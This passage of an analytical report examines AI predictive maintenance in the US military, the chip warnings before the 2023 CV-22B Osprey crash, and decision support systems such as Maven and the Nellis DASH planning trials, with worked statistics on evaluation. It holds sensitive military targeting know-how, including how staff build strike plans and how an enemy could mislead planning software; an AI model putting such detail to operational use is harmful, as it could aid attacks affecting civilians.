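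A poorly chosen metric could encourage unnecessary maintenance. In its pilot projects, the Navy aimed to cut reactive maintenance on the F/A-18 to 20 per cent of the total. Suppose a squadron does 100 jobs a month, 40 of them reactive. If false alarms added 100 jobs replacing sound parts, the reactive share would fall from 40 to 20 per cent, and the squadron would meet the target by wasting parts and labour. The Navy's newer measure, maintenance hours per flight hour, would show the extra work.

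### Crews who doubted the machine

On the USS Mason, the crew did not act on the software's first maintenance prompts. Navy officials told GAO that the sailors were sceptical for several reasons, including incorrect algorithms, so at least some of their doubt was justified. The Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew before a second demonstration, in which the crew acted on more of the prompts. Because the Navy made both changes at once, it is unclear whether the corrected algorithms or the coaching made the difference. A higher response rate is an improvement only if the prompts are correct. Officials from all four services described similar doubts and said that overworked maintainers were reluctant to spend time on equipment that had not yet broken.

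On the F-35 fighter, bad records have caused false alarms about sound aircraft. GAO reports on the F-35 separately, so its 2022 audit left the aircraft out. The fighter's logistics software, the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), keeps an electronic record for each tracked part. GAO reported in March 2020 that these records were often wrong, corrupt or missing, and that ALIS then signalled that an aircraft should stay on the ground when maintainers knew the part was correctly installed and safe. Squadron leaders sometimes flew the aircraft anyway and accepted the risk. They may usually have been right, but a crew that regularly overrides false alarms can find it harder to recognise a real one.

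### The chip warnings before the Osprey crash

On 29 November 2023, a US Air Force CV-22B Osprey crashed off the Japanese island of Yakushima, killing all eight people on board. The Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. A gearbox near each wingtip drives the rotor on that side. The crew received six warnings about the left gearbox before it failed.

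The warnings came from magnetic detectors in the gearbox, not from AI. The detectors collect metal particles, or chips, from the oil. When a chip bridges a detector's electrodes, the system passes a current through it to burn it off and displays a "chip burn" message in the cockpit. If three attempts fail, a more serious warning appears with a tone. Fixed rules then determine how urgently the crew should land. The case is relevant because the pilots had to decide how much to trust a machine's warning of a possible failure, as they would with an alert from a machine-learning model.

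The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* and Aerossurance's *Deadly Delay*, an analysis by an aviation safety consultancy, give this sequence:

| Local time | Warning | Instruction in the flight manual |
|---|---|---|
| 13:50 | First chip burn, and a second 23 seconds later | No landing required yet |
| About 14:03 | Third chip burn | Land as soon as practical |
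| 14:09 | Fourth chip burn | Land as soon as practical |
| 14:18 | Fifth chip burn | Land as soon as practical |
| 14:21 | Chips that would not burn off | Land as soon as possible |
| Just before 14:40 | Gearbox fails | |

The instruction to land "as soon as practical" advised against a long flight but let the pilot choose the landing site. At the third warning, an airfield was about 10 miles behind the aircraft, but the pilot continued the exercise on a route that would cross about 300 miles of open sea. After the sixth warning he turned towards Yakushima, about 60 miles away, although another island 36 miles away had a runway.

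Near Yakushima, the pilot waited for an airliner to take off. A new message then indicated that a chip detector had failed. The pilot said he was no longer worried, because he assumed that a faulty detector had caused the earlier warnings. The flight engineer reminded him that the chips warning was still showing. The new message was a sign of severe damage. Investigators later found that it had appeared because the detector "had so many chips on it, it couldn't keep up", as an Air Force general put it in the Manila Bulletin. Laboratory tests showed that the detection system had worked as designed.

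Chip burns were common and usually harmless. ABC News' *Japan Osprey crash caused by cracks in a gear and pilot's decision* explains that the burn-off system exists because chipping is so frequent. Aerossurance quotes a Military.com report that one of the pilots recalled more than 100 chip burns in about 15 minutes on an earlier flight, with no other sign of trouble. Military.com's reporters claimed to have seen unpublished cockpit records.

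But pilots can learn little about a rare and fatal fault from such experience. According to a press report that Aerossurance summarises, impurities in the metal had damaged 20 Osprey gears in 800,000 flying hours, or one every 40,000 hours. The pilot had flown Ospreys for 953 hours and could have flown many times as long without encountering such a fault, so he would have needed to learn about the danger from someone with data on the whole fleet.

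The office that manages the Osprey had such data. In its safety assessments, the office rated an internal gearbox failure as remote or improbable but recognised that it could destroy the aircraft and kill the crew. The accident board found that the office had not always passed these findings on to the services and had not changed crew training. According to ABC News' *Weak spots in metal may have led to fatal Osprey crash*, investigators believe the first chip warning was a sign of a crack in one of the gears.

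Even a small chance of such a failure would have justified landing. The Air Force paid about $92 million for each Osprey. If a precautionary landing costs $100,000, then by the cost rule for replacing gearboxes, landing is worthwhile once it reduces the chance of losing the aircraft by about 0.1 percentage points. Counting the lives on board would make that threshold much lower.

The U.S. Air Force's *CV-22 accident investigation report released* attributes the crash to both the gearbox failure and the crew's decision-making. Aerossurance considers the board's criticism of the crew partly hindsight, since nobody had properly explained the danger to them. Both views can be right, because the manual called for an early landing from the third warning on but left the decision to a pilot who had little reason to think the gearbox could fail so suddenly.

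The aircraft also had a vibration monitoring system, but the crew could not see its data, which maintainers downloaded after each flight. Aerossurance says the board found a detectable rise in vibration only in the last five minutes, while ABC News reports that the first vibration came five minutes before the first chip warning. Because these accounts conflict, it is unclear whether a live display would have given the crew a useful warning.

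After the crash, Air Force Special Operations Command tightened the rule, so its crews must now land as soon as practical after one chip warning and as soon as possible after the second. This will cause more unnecessary landings, which is reasonable because a missed fault can kill everyone on board. But the services still need to repair weak gears and share what they know. In March 2026, GAO told the Senate that the Pentagon still lacked a comprehensive way to ensure that known Osprey risks were addressed. In fiscal years 2023 and 2024, the Air Force's and Marine Corps' rates of serious Osprey accidents were 36 to 88 per cent above their averages for the previous eight years.

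### How maintainers catch wrong forecasts

A force can first run forecasts alongside its existing maintenance schedule. Engineers record each forecast and its date, mechanics service the aircraft as before, and both later compare the forecast with the part's condition. This also reduces the problem of missing proof, because the schedule decides when the part comes off, whatever the software predicted. Mechanics also have to inspect parts that had no alert, to find faults the software missed. Even during a trial, an alert on a critical part, such as a helicopter's main gearbox, calls for an immediate inspection. Military officials told GAO that it was especially important to keep up scheduled maintenance of safety-critical parts during the pilot projects.

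Lengthening a maintenance interval needs much stronger evidence than shortening one. Suppose an army wants to raise a gearbox's overhaul limit from 1,500 to 2,000 hours, provided that the failure rate in the extra 500 hours stays below one per 100,000 flying hours. If a trial of n hours produces no failures, the army can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n per hour. It would therefore need 300,000 hours without a failure, all flown on gearboxes with between 1,500 and 2,000 hours of use. Each gearbox can supply at most 500 of those hours, so the trial would need at least 600 gearboxes. Most fleets can't provide that many, so engineers have to add other evidence, such as bench tests on deliberately damaged gears.

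More accurate flight-hour data can also lengthen a maintenance interval by accident. Army officials told GAO that pilots often round up their flight hours to meet training requirements, so mechanics service aircraft earlier than the limits require. If pilots log 10 per cent too many hours, mechanics remove a gearbox with a 1,500-hour limit after about 1,364 actual hours. If the Army then switches to accurate hours from sensors and keeps the limit at 1,500, each gearbox will fly about 136 hours longer than before, although nobody has decided that this is safe.

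Inspecting removed parts is the most direct check on an alert, and it can reveal more than wreckage does. The Osprey investigators could not establish how the crack in the gear began because the failure destroyed the evidence. A gear removed at the first sign of damage may still show where the crack started. The depot that takes the gearbox apart has to report its findings to the people who maintain the model, even when it finds nothing wrong.

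In the Air Force, the last check is done by a production superintendent, who reviews an aircraft's maintenance records, looks over the aircraft and signs an "exceptional release" before the crew takes it. This can catch an overdue inspection or an unresolved alert, but not a fault that has left no trace in the records. The superintendent had no sign of trouble to act on before the Osprey's last flight. None of its 20 open maintenance items required grounding it, and mechanics had found no debris in its gearbox at the last major inspection, 34 flights earlier counting the crash flight.

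AI is now entering this approval process too. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the KC-46 tanker team uses AI in parts of its airworthiness evaluation to analyse documents faster and highlight abnormalities for engineers. If engineers read only the highlighted passages, they could miss problems that the software missed. They can test for this by reading a random sample of documents in full and counting the problems the software overlooked.

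### Spare parts and staffing rules

A correct forecast helps little if no spare part is available. The Air Force chose components of the KC-135 for predictive maintenance partly because it had enough replacements in stock, but after three years there were none left. Replacing parts early uses them up faster. If mechanics replace a part at 900 hours that would have lasted 1,000, the fleet needs about 11 per cent more of them in the long run, and demand jumps at the start because replacements happen sooner. New parts can take years to arrive, and planners base stock levels partly on past use. Forecasts can also reduce demand, since they may show that mechanics have been replacing some parts too often.

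Supply rules are also written for parts that have already broken. Units generally have to hand in a broken part before they receive a new one, because depots overhaul the old parts for reuse. The Air Force and Navy arranged exceptions for their pilot projects so that units could hand in working parts that the software predicted would fail.

A unit that saves maintenance hours may lose posts, because the services base the number of maintainers partly on recorded maintenance hours. The Army gave the company in Hawaii a temporary exemption so that its mechanics could use the saved time on other work. Without such an exemption, maintainers have a reason to resist even good forecasts. They are also short of time. The services lost about 29,000 uniformed maintainers between 2007 and 2021, and staff at one site that GAO visited said that documenting predictive maintenance separately took time from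 more urgent repairs.

The data can also be hard to move. Army maintainers did not have enough portable computers to download readings from their vehicles. The Navy began reading some ship sensors once a second instead of once an hour, while the link from ship to shore remained limited.

### What a sound evaluation would compare

To measure what forecasts achieve, a service has to compare similar equipment maintained with and without them over the same period. Suppose availability rises from 60 to 66 per cent among helicopters that use forecasts, and from 60 to 64 per cent among those that don't. The forecasts account for about 2 percentage points of the rise, and something else, perhaps a better supply of parts, accounts for the other 4. A service that looked only at the first group would wrongly credit the forecasts with all 6 points.

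The Army had an opportunity to do this with its Chinooks, up to 35 per cent of which still lacked sensors in early 2022. It had already equipped every Apache and Black Hawk, so no aircraft of those types remained for comparison. When a service can't keep an unequipped group for comparison, it can use earlier trends to estimate what would have happened otherwise. The US Congressional Budget Office's *The Effects of Large-Scale Maintenance Actions* did this for six Air Force fleets, comparing their availability after major work, such as new engines or structural upgrades, with the level expected without it. The study was not about predictive maintenance, but the same approach would suit it.

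The choice of equipment can also affect the results. The Air Force picked the B-1 and KC-135 partly because officers or offices responsible for them favoured the approach. The Navy picked a class of destroyers with unusually reliable data. Results from keen units with good data are likely to look better than results from the rest of the force. A service that can't equip every unit at once can draw lots to decide which go first and use the others for comparison until their turn comes.

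Aircraft availability alone is a poor test of predictive maintenance. The Army says Chinook battalions avoided $24 million in costs through predictive maintenance, yet according to GAO the CH-47F Chinook missed its availability goal every year from 2015 to 2024. The forecasts may still have helped, since a shortage of depot workers also kept aircraft on the ground. An evaluation should therefore also count total maintenance hours and parts used per flight hour, so that needless replacements count against the system.

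Accidents are too rare for a comparison of a few dozen aircraft to show whether forecasts prevent them. Evaluators can instead count the faults that mechanics confirm after an alert, the working parts they remove because of false alarms, and the failures that occur without an alert.

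## How decision support systems turn data into options for commanders

A maintenance forecast usually concerns one part of one machine, while a military staff has to combine information about hundreds of things. To bomb an enemy fuel depot, for example, planners need to know where it is, which bomb would destroy it, which aircraft can carry that bomb, whether the crew is qualified to drop it and where the aircraft can refuel. Decision support systems gather this information and turn it into options that a commander can compare.

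### Six functions

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list six functions of such a system. For the fuel depot, they would work like this:

- Ingest: the software collects satellite images, intelligence reports, weather data and the state of friendly units, and links the items that concern the same place or object.
- Generate: it produces information for each user's job. A targeting officer, for example, sees signs that the depot is active.
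- Enable: users build their own maps, charts and checklists, and change them as the situation changes.
- Automate: once a person has approved the attack, the software fills in and sends the orders.
- Share: other authorised users get the same information, without the details that an ally may not see.
- Interface: the software exchanges data directly with older military systems, so nobody has to retype the depot's coordinates.

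Despite its benefit, sharing a record between headquarters can make errors harder to notice. If two headquarters keep separate records, staff may notice a wrong coordinate in one because it disagrees with the other, but if both use the same record, they have nothing to compare it with.

### A fuel depot in the air tasking cycle

The air tasking cycle is the US procedure for planning a day's air missions, often against hundreds of targets. Planning starts 72 hours before the flying day begins. The Air Force has several newer planning tools, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found none that manages the whole process. They propose a decision support system for the middle of the cycle. The table shows what software could contribute at each step, including assessment, where some tools already help.

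| Time | Step | What software could produce | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 06:00–18:00 | Set goals | Outside the proposal | What the air campaign should achieve |
| Monday 18:00 to Tuesday 18:00 | List targets | One current record per target, and a draft list | Whether the depot belongs on the list, and how high |
| Tuesday 06:00 to Wednesday 12:00 | Choose weapons | A summary of available bombs, aircraft and crews | Which weapon to use and how to fly the attack |
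| Same period | Allocate aircraft | A schedule covering every mission | Whether to accept or change the schedule |
| Wednesday 12:00–18:00 | Write orders | Draft orders with call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling times | Whether the orders are correct |
| Thursday 06:00 to Friday 06:00 | Fly | An updated map of the situation | Whether to continue, change or cancel a mission |
| During and after | Assess | Sorted mission reports and images | Whether the attack worked |

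Planners build the target list mostly in spreadsheets and slides, and different headquarters often hold different copies. Suppose an analyst learns on Tuesday that displaced families are sheltering at a depot on the list, and the staff moves it to the no-strike list, which names places that forces may not attack. A planner still using Monday's copy could send aircraft there anyway. A single shared record would prevent this mistake, provided someone enters the new information.

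Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that AI can reliably choose weapons or plan the details of an attack, so they would leave those tasks to experienced officers. They consider software ideally suited to allocating aircraft, which resembles scheduling parcel deliveries. Software could draft the schedule in minutes, and they think that allocating aircraft, including human review, might take a few hours instead of 12 to 18.

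Software would also make late changes easier. The target list closes on Tuesday evening. If the commander decides on Wednesday morning to add 30 targets, planners have to move aircraft from other missions, which changes the tankers, escorts and timings of those missions. One of the two researchers saw such delays repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Software can work out these changes quickly and offer several revised schedules, but the commander still has to decide which of the original targets can wait.

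### Different techniques make different errors

The oldest decision aids apply fixed formulas. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of calculating an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same inputs always give the same answer, so an engineer can trace a mistake. With a learned model, it is often hard to trace how an input led to an output.

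Image classifiers label objects in pictures, such as tanks or fuel lorries. They miss some objects and mislabel others, especially when the pictures differ from those used in training. A classifier trained on European winter scenes may do badly in a desert, and one trained on sharp images may fail on blurred ones. Most also give a confidence score, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that a wrong label can have a high score.

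Data fusion combines reports from different sensors into one picture, and its typical error is matching those reports incorrectly. Suppose a drone films a missile launcher at 10:00, and a radar detects one two kilometres away at 10:20. If the software wrongly treats them as one launcher that moved, the commander may overlook the second. The software could also count one launcher as two, and the commander may then send aircraft to a place the launcher has already left.

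Optimisation software searches for the plan that best meets a stated goal within stated limits. If someone leaves out a limit, the software can produce a plan that meets the stated goal but won't work in practice. In an example from Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, a target requires four cruise missiles of a particular type, and a squadron has two available pilots and two aircraft that can each carry two missiles. The plan looks complete, but the system has no record of whether the pilots are qualified to use that missile. Squadrons often keep such details in their own files, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider access to them a bigger obstacle than writing the software.

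Language models can leave out important details as well as invent false ones. If a model summarises ten reports on the depot and omits the only one that mentions families, the summary will read as smoothly as a complete one. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would limit these models to narrow tasks, such as preparing versions of documents that allies are allowed to see.

Errors can pass from one technique to the next. Suppose a classifier labels a civilian fuel store as a military depot with 70 per cent confidence. Fusion software puts a depot on the map, optimisation software assigns two aircraft to it, and a language model writes a briefing about "the enemy fuel depot". Unless developers make each step pass on the 70 per cent figure, the commander will see a finished plan that doesn't show the label was uncertain.

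### Maven Smart System

Maven Smart System, built by the American data company Palantir, combines all these techniques. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image classifiers draw yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite images or drone video. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

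When a user selects a possible target, the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack it, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the attack and watch the result in the same program. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels, and Palantir says that people select and approve the targets, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story published by Newsmax.

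Language models let users ask questions about the data in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. CSIS reports that Maven has relied on Claude, a model made by Anthropic. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. A replacement model may make different mistakes, so the Pentagon would have to repeat any tests it had run with Claude.

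The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which specialises in rapid deployment, first tried Maven in August 2020, and the trial did not go especially well. Use has since grown quickly, from about 20,000 users in May 2025 to 50,000 in January 2026. By September 2026 the system had more than 100,000 users, a Pentagon official told a conference, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, which gives it stable long-term funding. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

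The Pentagon now uses Maven for more tasks. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Executive Gov, a news site for government contractors, lists supply, budgeting and force readiness among Maven's newer uses.

### Did 20 people do the work of 2,000?

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that in 2022, 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had required 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The claim comes from the 18th Airborne Corps and its Scarlet Dragon exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which studied the exercises through interviews and a visit to one of them, reports that the corps matched the performance of the invasion's time-critical targeting cell, which handled urgent targets and was reputed to be the most efficient in US military history.

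But the two numbers seem to cover different groups of people. The corps had about 20 people in its targeting cell, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". That wording suggests the larger number includes people who supported the cell from outside. A fair comparison would also count those who support Maven's users, such as intelligence analysts, data engineers and some staff at the 21 or more companies that helped develop the system.

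The conditions also differed, since the 2003 cell worked in a real war, while the exercises began with simulations and ended with troops firing live rounds at practice targets. The date of the result is uncertain because CSIS links it to exercises in 2023 and 2024 instead of 2022.

The comparison gives no error rate for either cell, so it doesn't show how often they misidentified a target or harmed civilians. The corps's commander judged the project by how efficient targeting became, but a small cell might process as many targets as a large one and make more or fewer mistakes. Probasco's evidence makes a large reduction in labour plausible, but it does not establish a hundredfold reduction or show that the quality of decisions stayed the same.

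Army leaders hope to use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to attack or dismiss. If 20 people split those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. The reported pace in war has been slower. Stanley said that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war with Iran, or about 14 an hour. CSIS puts the number struck in the first 24 hours at more than 1,000, or over 40 an hour, and says this is ten times what was possible before Maven. These figures don't show how many of the targets struck were the right ones. CSIS also says that Maven can speed up targeting without harming the quality of analysis or judgement, but its figures cover only speed and staffing.

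### Agent Network and GenAI.mil

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project to build AI agents for commanders. An AI agent is a program, usually based on a language model, that carries out a task in several steps and can use other software. The Pacific, Southern and European Commands are partners, and the project's first uses are military decision-making and "predictive targeting", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*.

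According to the official description summarised in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026), the network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The Pentagon says that people will keep authority over targeting decisions. At the launch it promised rigorous testing, so its claims about precision and lower risk to civilians were still goals.

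GenAI.mil is a general office tool. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and in August 2026 added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Executive Gov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports that the new versions handle unclassified material, including sensitive documents, and that the ChatGPT version is meant for planning, policy, logistics and administration. In September an official said the platform had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

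BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports early praise for GenAI.mil's help with memos and slides, and officials' worries about invented facts and leaks of sensitive data. The tool doesn't pick targets, but a logistics officer might use it to reconcile supply reports. If it leaves a shipment out of the summary, a commander may choose a plan that the force can't supply.

### Ukraine, Israel and China

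Much less is public about systems outside the United States. Nadibaidze and colleagues reviewed the evidence up to September 2024 and found it hard to establish which technologies a system contained or what part it played in a particular attack.

Ukraine's Delta puts information from drones, satellites and troops on a shared digital map. It mainly shows commanders where enemy and friendly forces are, though such a map also helps them choose targets. The Ukrainian government, which owns Delta, has promoted it openly, but judging its reliability requires figures on how often the map is wrong or out of date.

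Official statements and press reports differ on how much Israel's decision support systems influence targeting. In a June 2024 statement, the Israeli military described its systems as data technologies for processing intelligence, and it maintains that analysts make the decisions. Press investigations, based largely on accounts from unnamed officers, describe a much stronger influence, with Gospel recommending buildings to attack and Lavender marking people as suspected militants. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute because they can't inspect the software or the records of individual strikes.

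Evidence on China comes partly from procurement documents, in which the military describes what it wants to buy. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an American defence website, some of these documents present decision support partly as a way to make up for weaknesses among Chinese officers. Such documents show the military's plans and worries, but not whether a system is in service or works.

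### The case for adoption

Supporters of decision support systems point first to the volume of data, such as the unwatched drone video that led to Project Maven. In 2022 an executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Drew Cukor, the first head of Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and only 3 per cent analysing it. Even an imperfect classifier can help, since much of the drone video would otherwise have gone unwatched.

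They also argue that speed matters because targets move. A missile launcher may stay in one place for half an hour, which is too short if staff have to copy the launcher's position from one system to another several times. Stanley said that staffs used to move such detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

Smaller headquarters could be safer too. A large command post needs many vehicles, generators and radios, which drones and electronic sensors can find. The War on the Rocks article proposes using AI to reduce the number of officers who collect and format information, while keeping the experienced ones who can challenge it. It cites a trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which software drafted plans much faster than people did. But it warns against cutting staff too far, because a small staff may not cope if its network fails or it loses a key officer.

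Software can also prevent some mistakes. A tired officer may swap two digits of a coordinate or open last week's target list, and direct links between systems remove many chances for such mistakes. The benefit is clearest for routine work such as assigning radio frequencies, where a computer can check every entry against a fixed rule.

The same improvements could reduce civilian harm. An up-to-date no-strike list, or a better picture of where civilians are, might stop an attack that staff would otherwise approve. People working without Maven have made fatal mistakes, so a fair test would compare the software with existing practice rather than with perfection. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could reduce or increase civilian harm, depending largely on how well leaders introduce and supervise it.

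The effect will also depend on what commanders do with the time they save. If software cuts the time needed to allocate aircraft from 15 hours to 3, the staff could spend the other 12 checking targets and comparing alternatives. The commander could instead strike half a day sooner, or plan more strikes with fewer people. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list pressure to cut both time and staff among the risks of these systems.

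## What makes advice to a commander reliable

When a developer calls a decision support system reliable, the word can mean any of four things. In the plan to bomb the enemy fuel depot, they are:

- Accuracy: the software's factual claims are true. The depot is where the map shows it, and it still holds fuel.
- Calibration: the stated confidence matches the actual frequency. Of the sites that the software labels as depots with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 per cent are depots.
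- Feasibility: the force can carry out the plan. The aircraft have the range, the crews are qualified and the bombs suit the target.
- Robustness: the advice stays good when conditions change or the enemy deceives. The plan still works if cloud covers the depot, and the software notices if the enemy has moved the fuel and left empty tanks behind.

A system can meet one standard of reliability and still fail another. A plan can be feasible, with suitable aircraft and enough fuel, but target the wrong building. Calibrated software can also be useless. Suppose 30 of every 100 lorries on a road are military. A program that gives every lorry a 30 per cent chance of being military is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify which ones are. A better program might give 25 lorries an 80 per cent chance, of which 20 turn out to be military, and the other 75 about a 13 per cent chance, of which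 10 do. Both programs are calibrated, so evaluators need another measure to compare them. One such measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the lorry is military and 0 if it isn't. The first program scores 0.21 and the second 0.13, where lower is better.

### Why plans are hard to score

Analysts can check the label a system gives an object once someone has looked more closely at the object. They can also check much of a plan's feasibility in advance, for example by calculating an aircraft's range from its fuel and load. It is much harder to tell whether a plan was a good one, because nobody tries the alternatives.

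Choosing the plan with the highest score adds its own bias. Suppose software compares ten plans, each of which has a 60 per cent chance of success. Its estimates are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest of the ten estimates will then average about 75 per cent, but the plan the commander picks will still have a 60 per cent chance of success. The estimates for the plans that commanders carry out will therefore tend to be too high, even though the estimates for all the plans are right on average. Engineers could correct for this if they knew how large the errors were, but they would need the results of many similar plans to find out.

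Forecasts about the enemy are even less reliable. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published *Beyond Targeting*, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from those that involve people, for which analysts lack accurate models and directly observed data. Records of combat are also scarce. No amount of data can show for certain what an enemy will do, because the enemy may not have decided yet.

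The enemy can also react to the advice. Suppose aircraft can approach a target from the north or the south, and the enemy has enough missiles to guard only one side. The chances of success are:

| Route | Enemy guards the north | Enemy guards the south |
|---|---|---|
| North | 40% | 90% |
| South | 70% | 40% |

If the enemy has always guarded the south, software trained on past missions will recommend attacking from the north and correctly report that 90 per cent of such attacks succeeded. Once the enemy notices the pattern and moves its missiles north, the success rate drops to 40 per cent. If the attacker instead chooses at random, taking the north 37.5 per cent of the time and the south otherwise, its chance of success is about 59 per cent whichever side the enemy guards, the most that any mix can guarantee. The 90 per cent rate is higher, but it holds only while the enemy keeps guarding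 the south.

A robustness score depends on who was trying to fool the system, so testers need an opposing team that studies the software and keeps looking for new ways to mislead it.

### The Nellis trials

The best-known figures on machine-made plans come from a series of US Air Force trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The trials took place at an unclassified Las Vegas office of a unit based at Nellis Air Force Base. In each trial, six companies and a team of military programmers built software for one step of planning. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets, then tried the software in a simulated conflict.

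Three accounts give the main results for 2025: Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's report on the third trial.

| Trial | Task | Speed | Quality |
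|---|---|---|---|
| April | Work out possible actions, such as striking or resupplying a unit | Seven times faster with AI | Machine errors "on par with human error" |
| July | Choose a weapon for each target | Software answered in under 10 seconds | Accuracy on par with people; one tool about 70% valid |
| September | Build courses of action | Software under a minute, people about 19 minutes | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |

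The September result has attracted the most attention. The problems included planning a long-range strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. Junior and senior American, Canadian and British personnel took part. The Air Force counted a course of action as good if it was "viable and tactically valid", which War on the Rocks explains as being able to work within limits such as fuel and the make-up of the force. The 97 per cent therefore measures feasibility, not the chance that a plan would beat a real enemy.

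The Air Force's published accounts do not give the number of plans or the scoring rule, or say who applied it. Even a small number of plans could show a real difference between the software and people. If the best tool had produced 29 good plans out of 30, a 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 83 to 99 per cent. If people had produced 12 out of 25, theirs would run from about 30 to 67 per cent. But this calculation assumes that each plan is an independent test, and several plans for the same problem may share a fault. The missing scoring rule is a more serious omission, because a rule that checked only fuel and timing would favour a computer. A judge who knew which plans came from software might also have marked them differently.

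The 97 per cent is also the score of the best of seven tools, while the 48 per cent is for people in general. Picking the best tool after the test inflates its score. If every tool had an 85 per cent chance of producing a viable plan, and each produced 30 plans, the top score would average about 93 per cent through luck alone. The Air Force could remove this effect by running the winning tool on new problems or publishing the scores of all seven.

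### What the software and the staff had to work with

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the trials, listed further reservations in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, ranging from the commander's general aims to spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. The company with the 97 per cent tool had put the data into a uniform format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written material before its software was run on the problems. In a real headquarters someone would have to do the same work, often with spreadsheets that each squadron lays out differently. If that takes two hours, the first plan takes two hours and a minute, although later plans that use the same data would still be fast.

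The human score is probably lower than it would be in ordinary work. The organisers deliberately set problems outside the participants' normal training, put them under time pressure and replaced their classified networks with unclassified imitations. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. Ohlund said that people forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing, while the best tools retained everything. This is an advantage for software, since staffs also face unfamiliar problems in war. But the human score of 48 per cent is little guide to how an experienced staff would do on a familiar problem.

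The other common reservation is that the trial lasted only two weeks. Tools built that quickly may improve with more work, but such a short trial in one simulated conflict can't show how they cope with months of changing data. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Weather, which can close an airfield or hide a target, wasn't fully part of the simulation, so organisers announced its effects themselves. None of the Air Force's accounts describes an opposing team that tried to deceive the software.

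First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the participants, called some of the machine's plans "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good foundation. Her remark is consistent with the 97 per cent figure, since a feasible plan can still need a lot of improvement. The Air Force might learn more from comparing the same crew with and without a machine's draft than from comparing software with people. It could measure how long the crew takes to finish a plan each way, and how good the plan is.

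### Poorer results in the same series

The July trial went less well. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. But Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the trials, told reporters that not all the machine's plans would work. In an example he gave in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software might match a target with a heat-seeking weapon without accounting for cloud that would block the weapon's sensor. A plan like this looks sensible, and only someone who knows both the weapon and the forecast will spot the mistake.

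Officials also described the speed gain in very different ways. Dividing the times by the number of plans gives a 400-fold gain. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Ohlund put the gain at 16-fold. The two figures probably measure different things, such as the software's running time and the time a crew needed with its help. Only the time until a checked plan is ready matters to a commander.

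Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent 30 seconds checking each one would need two and a half hours per problem. But crews see a ranked list, so the share of valid plans among the top few matters far more than the share among all 300.

A long list of plans is also a weaker safeguard than it seems, because plans from one program often share its mistakes. If each of ten plans independently had a 70 per cent chance of being valid, all ten would fail only about 6 times in a million. But if the program ignores cloud and every plan uses a heat-seeking weapon, all ten would fail on a cloudy day. The Department of War's account mentions a tool with a shared fault of this kind. One correction would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent, though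 the higher figure is an estimate.

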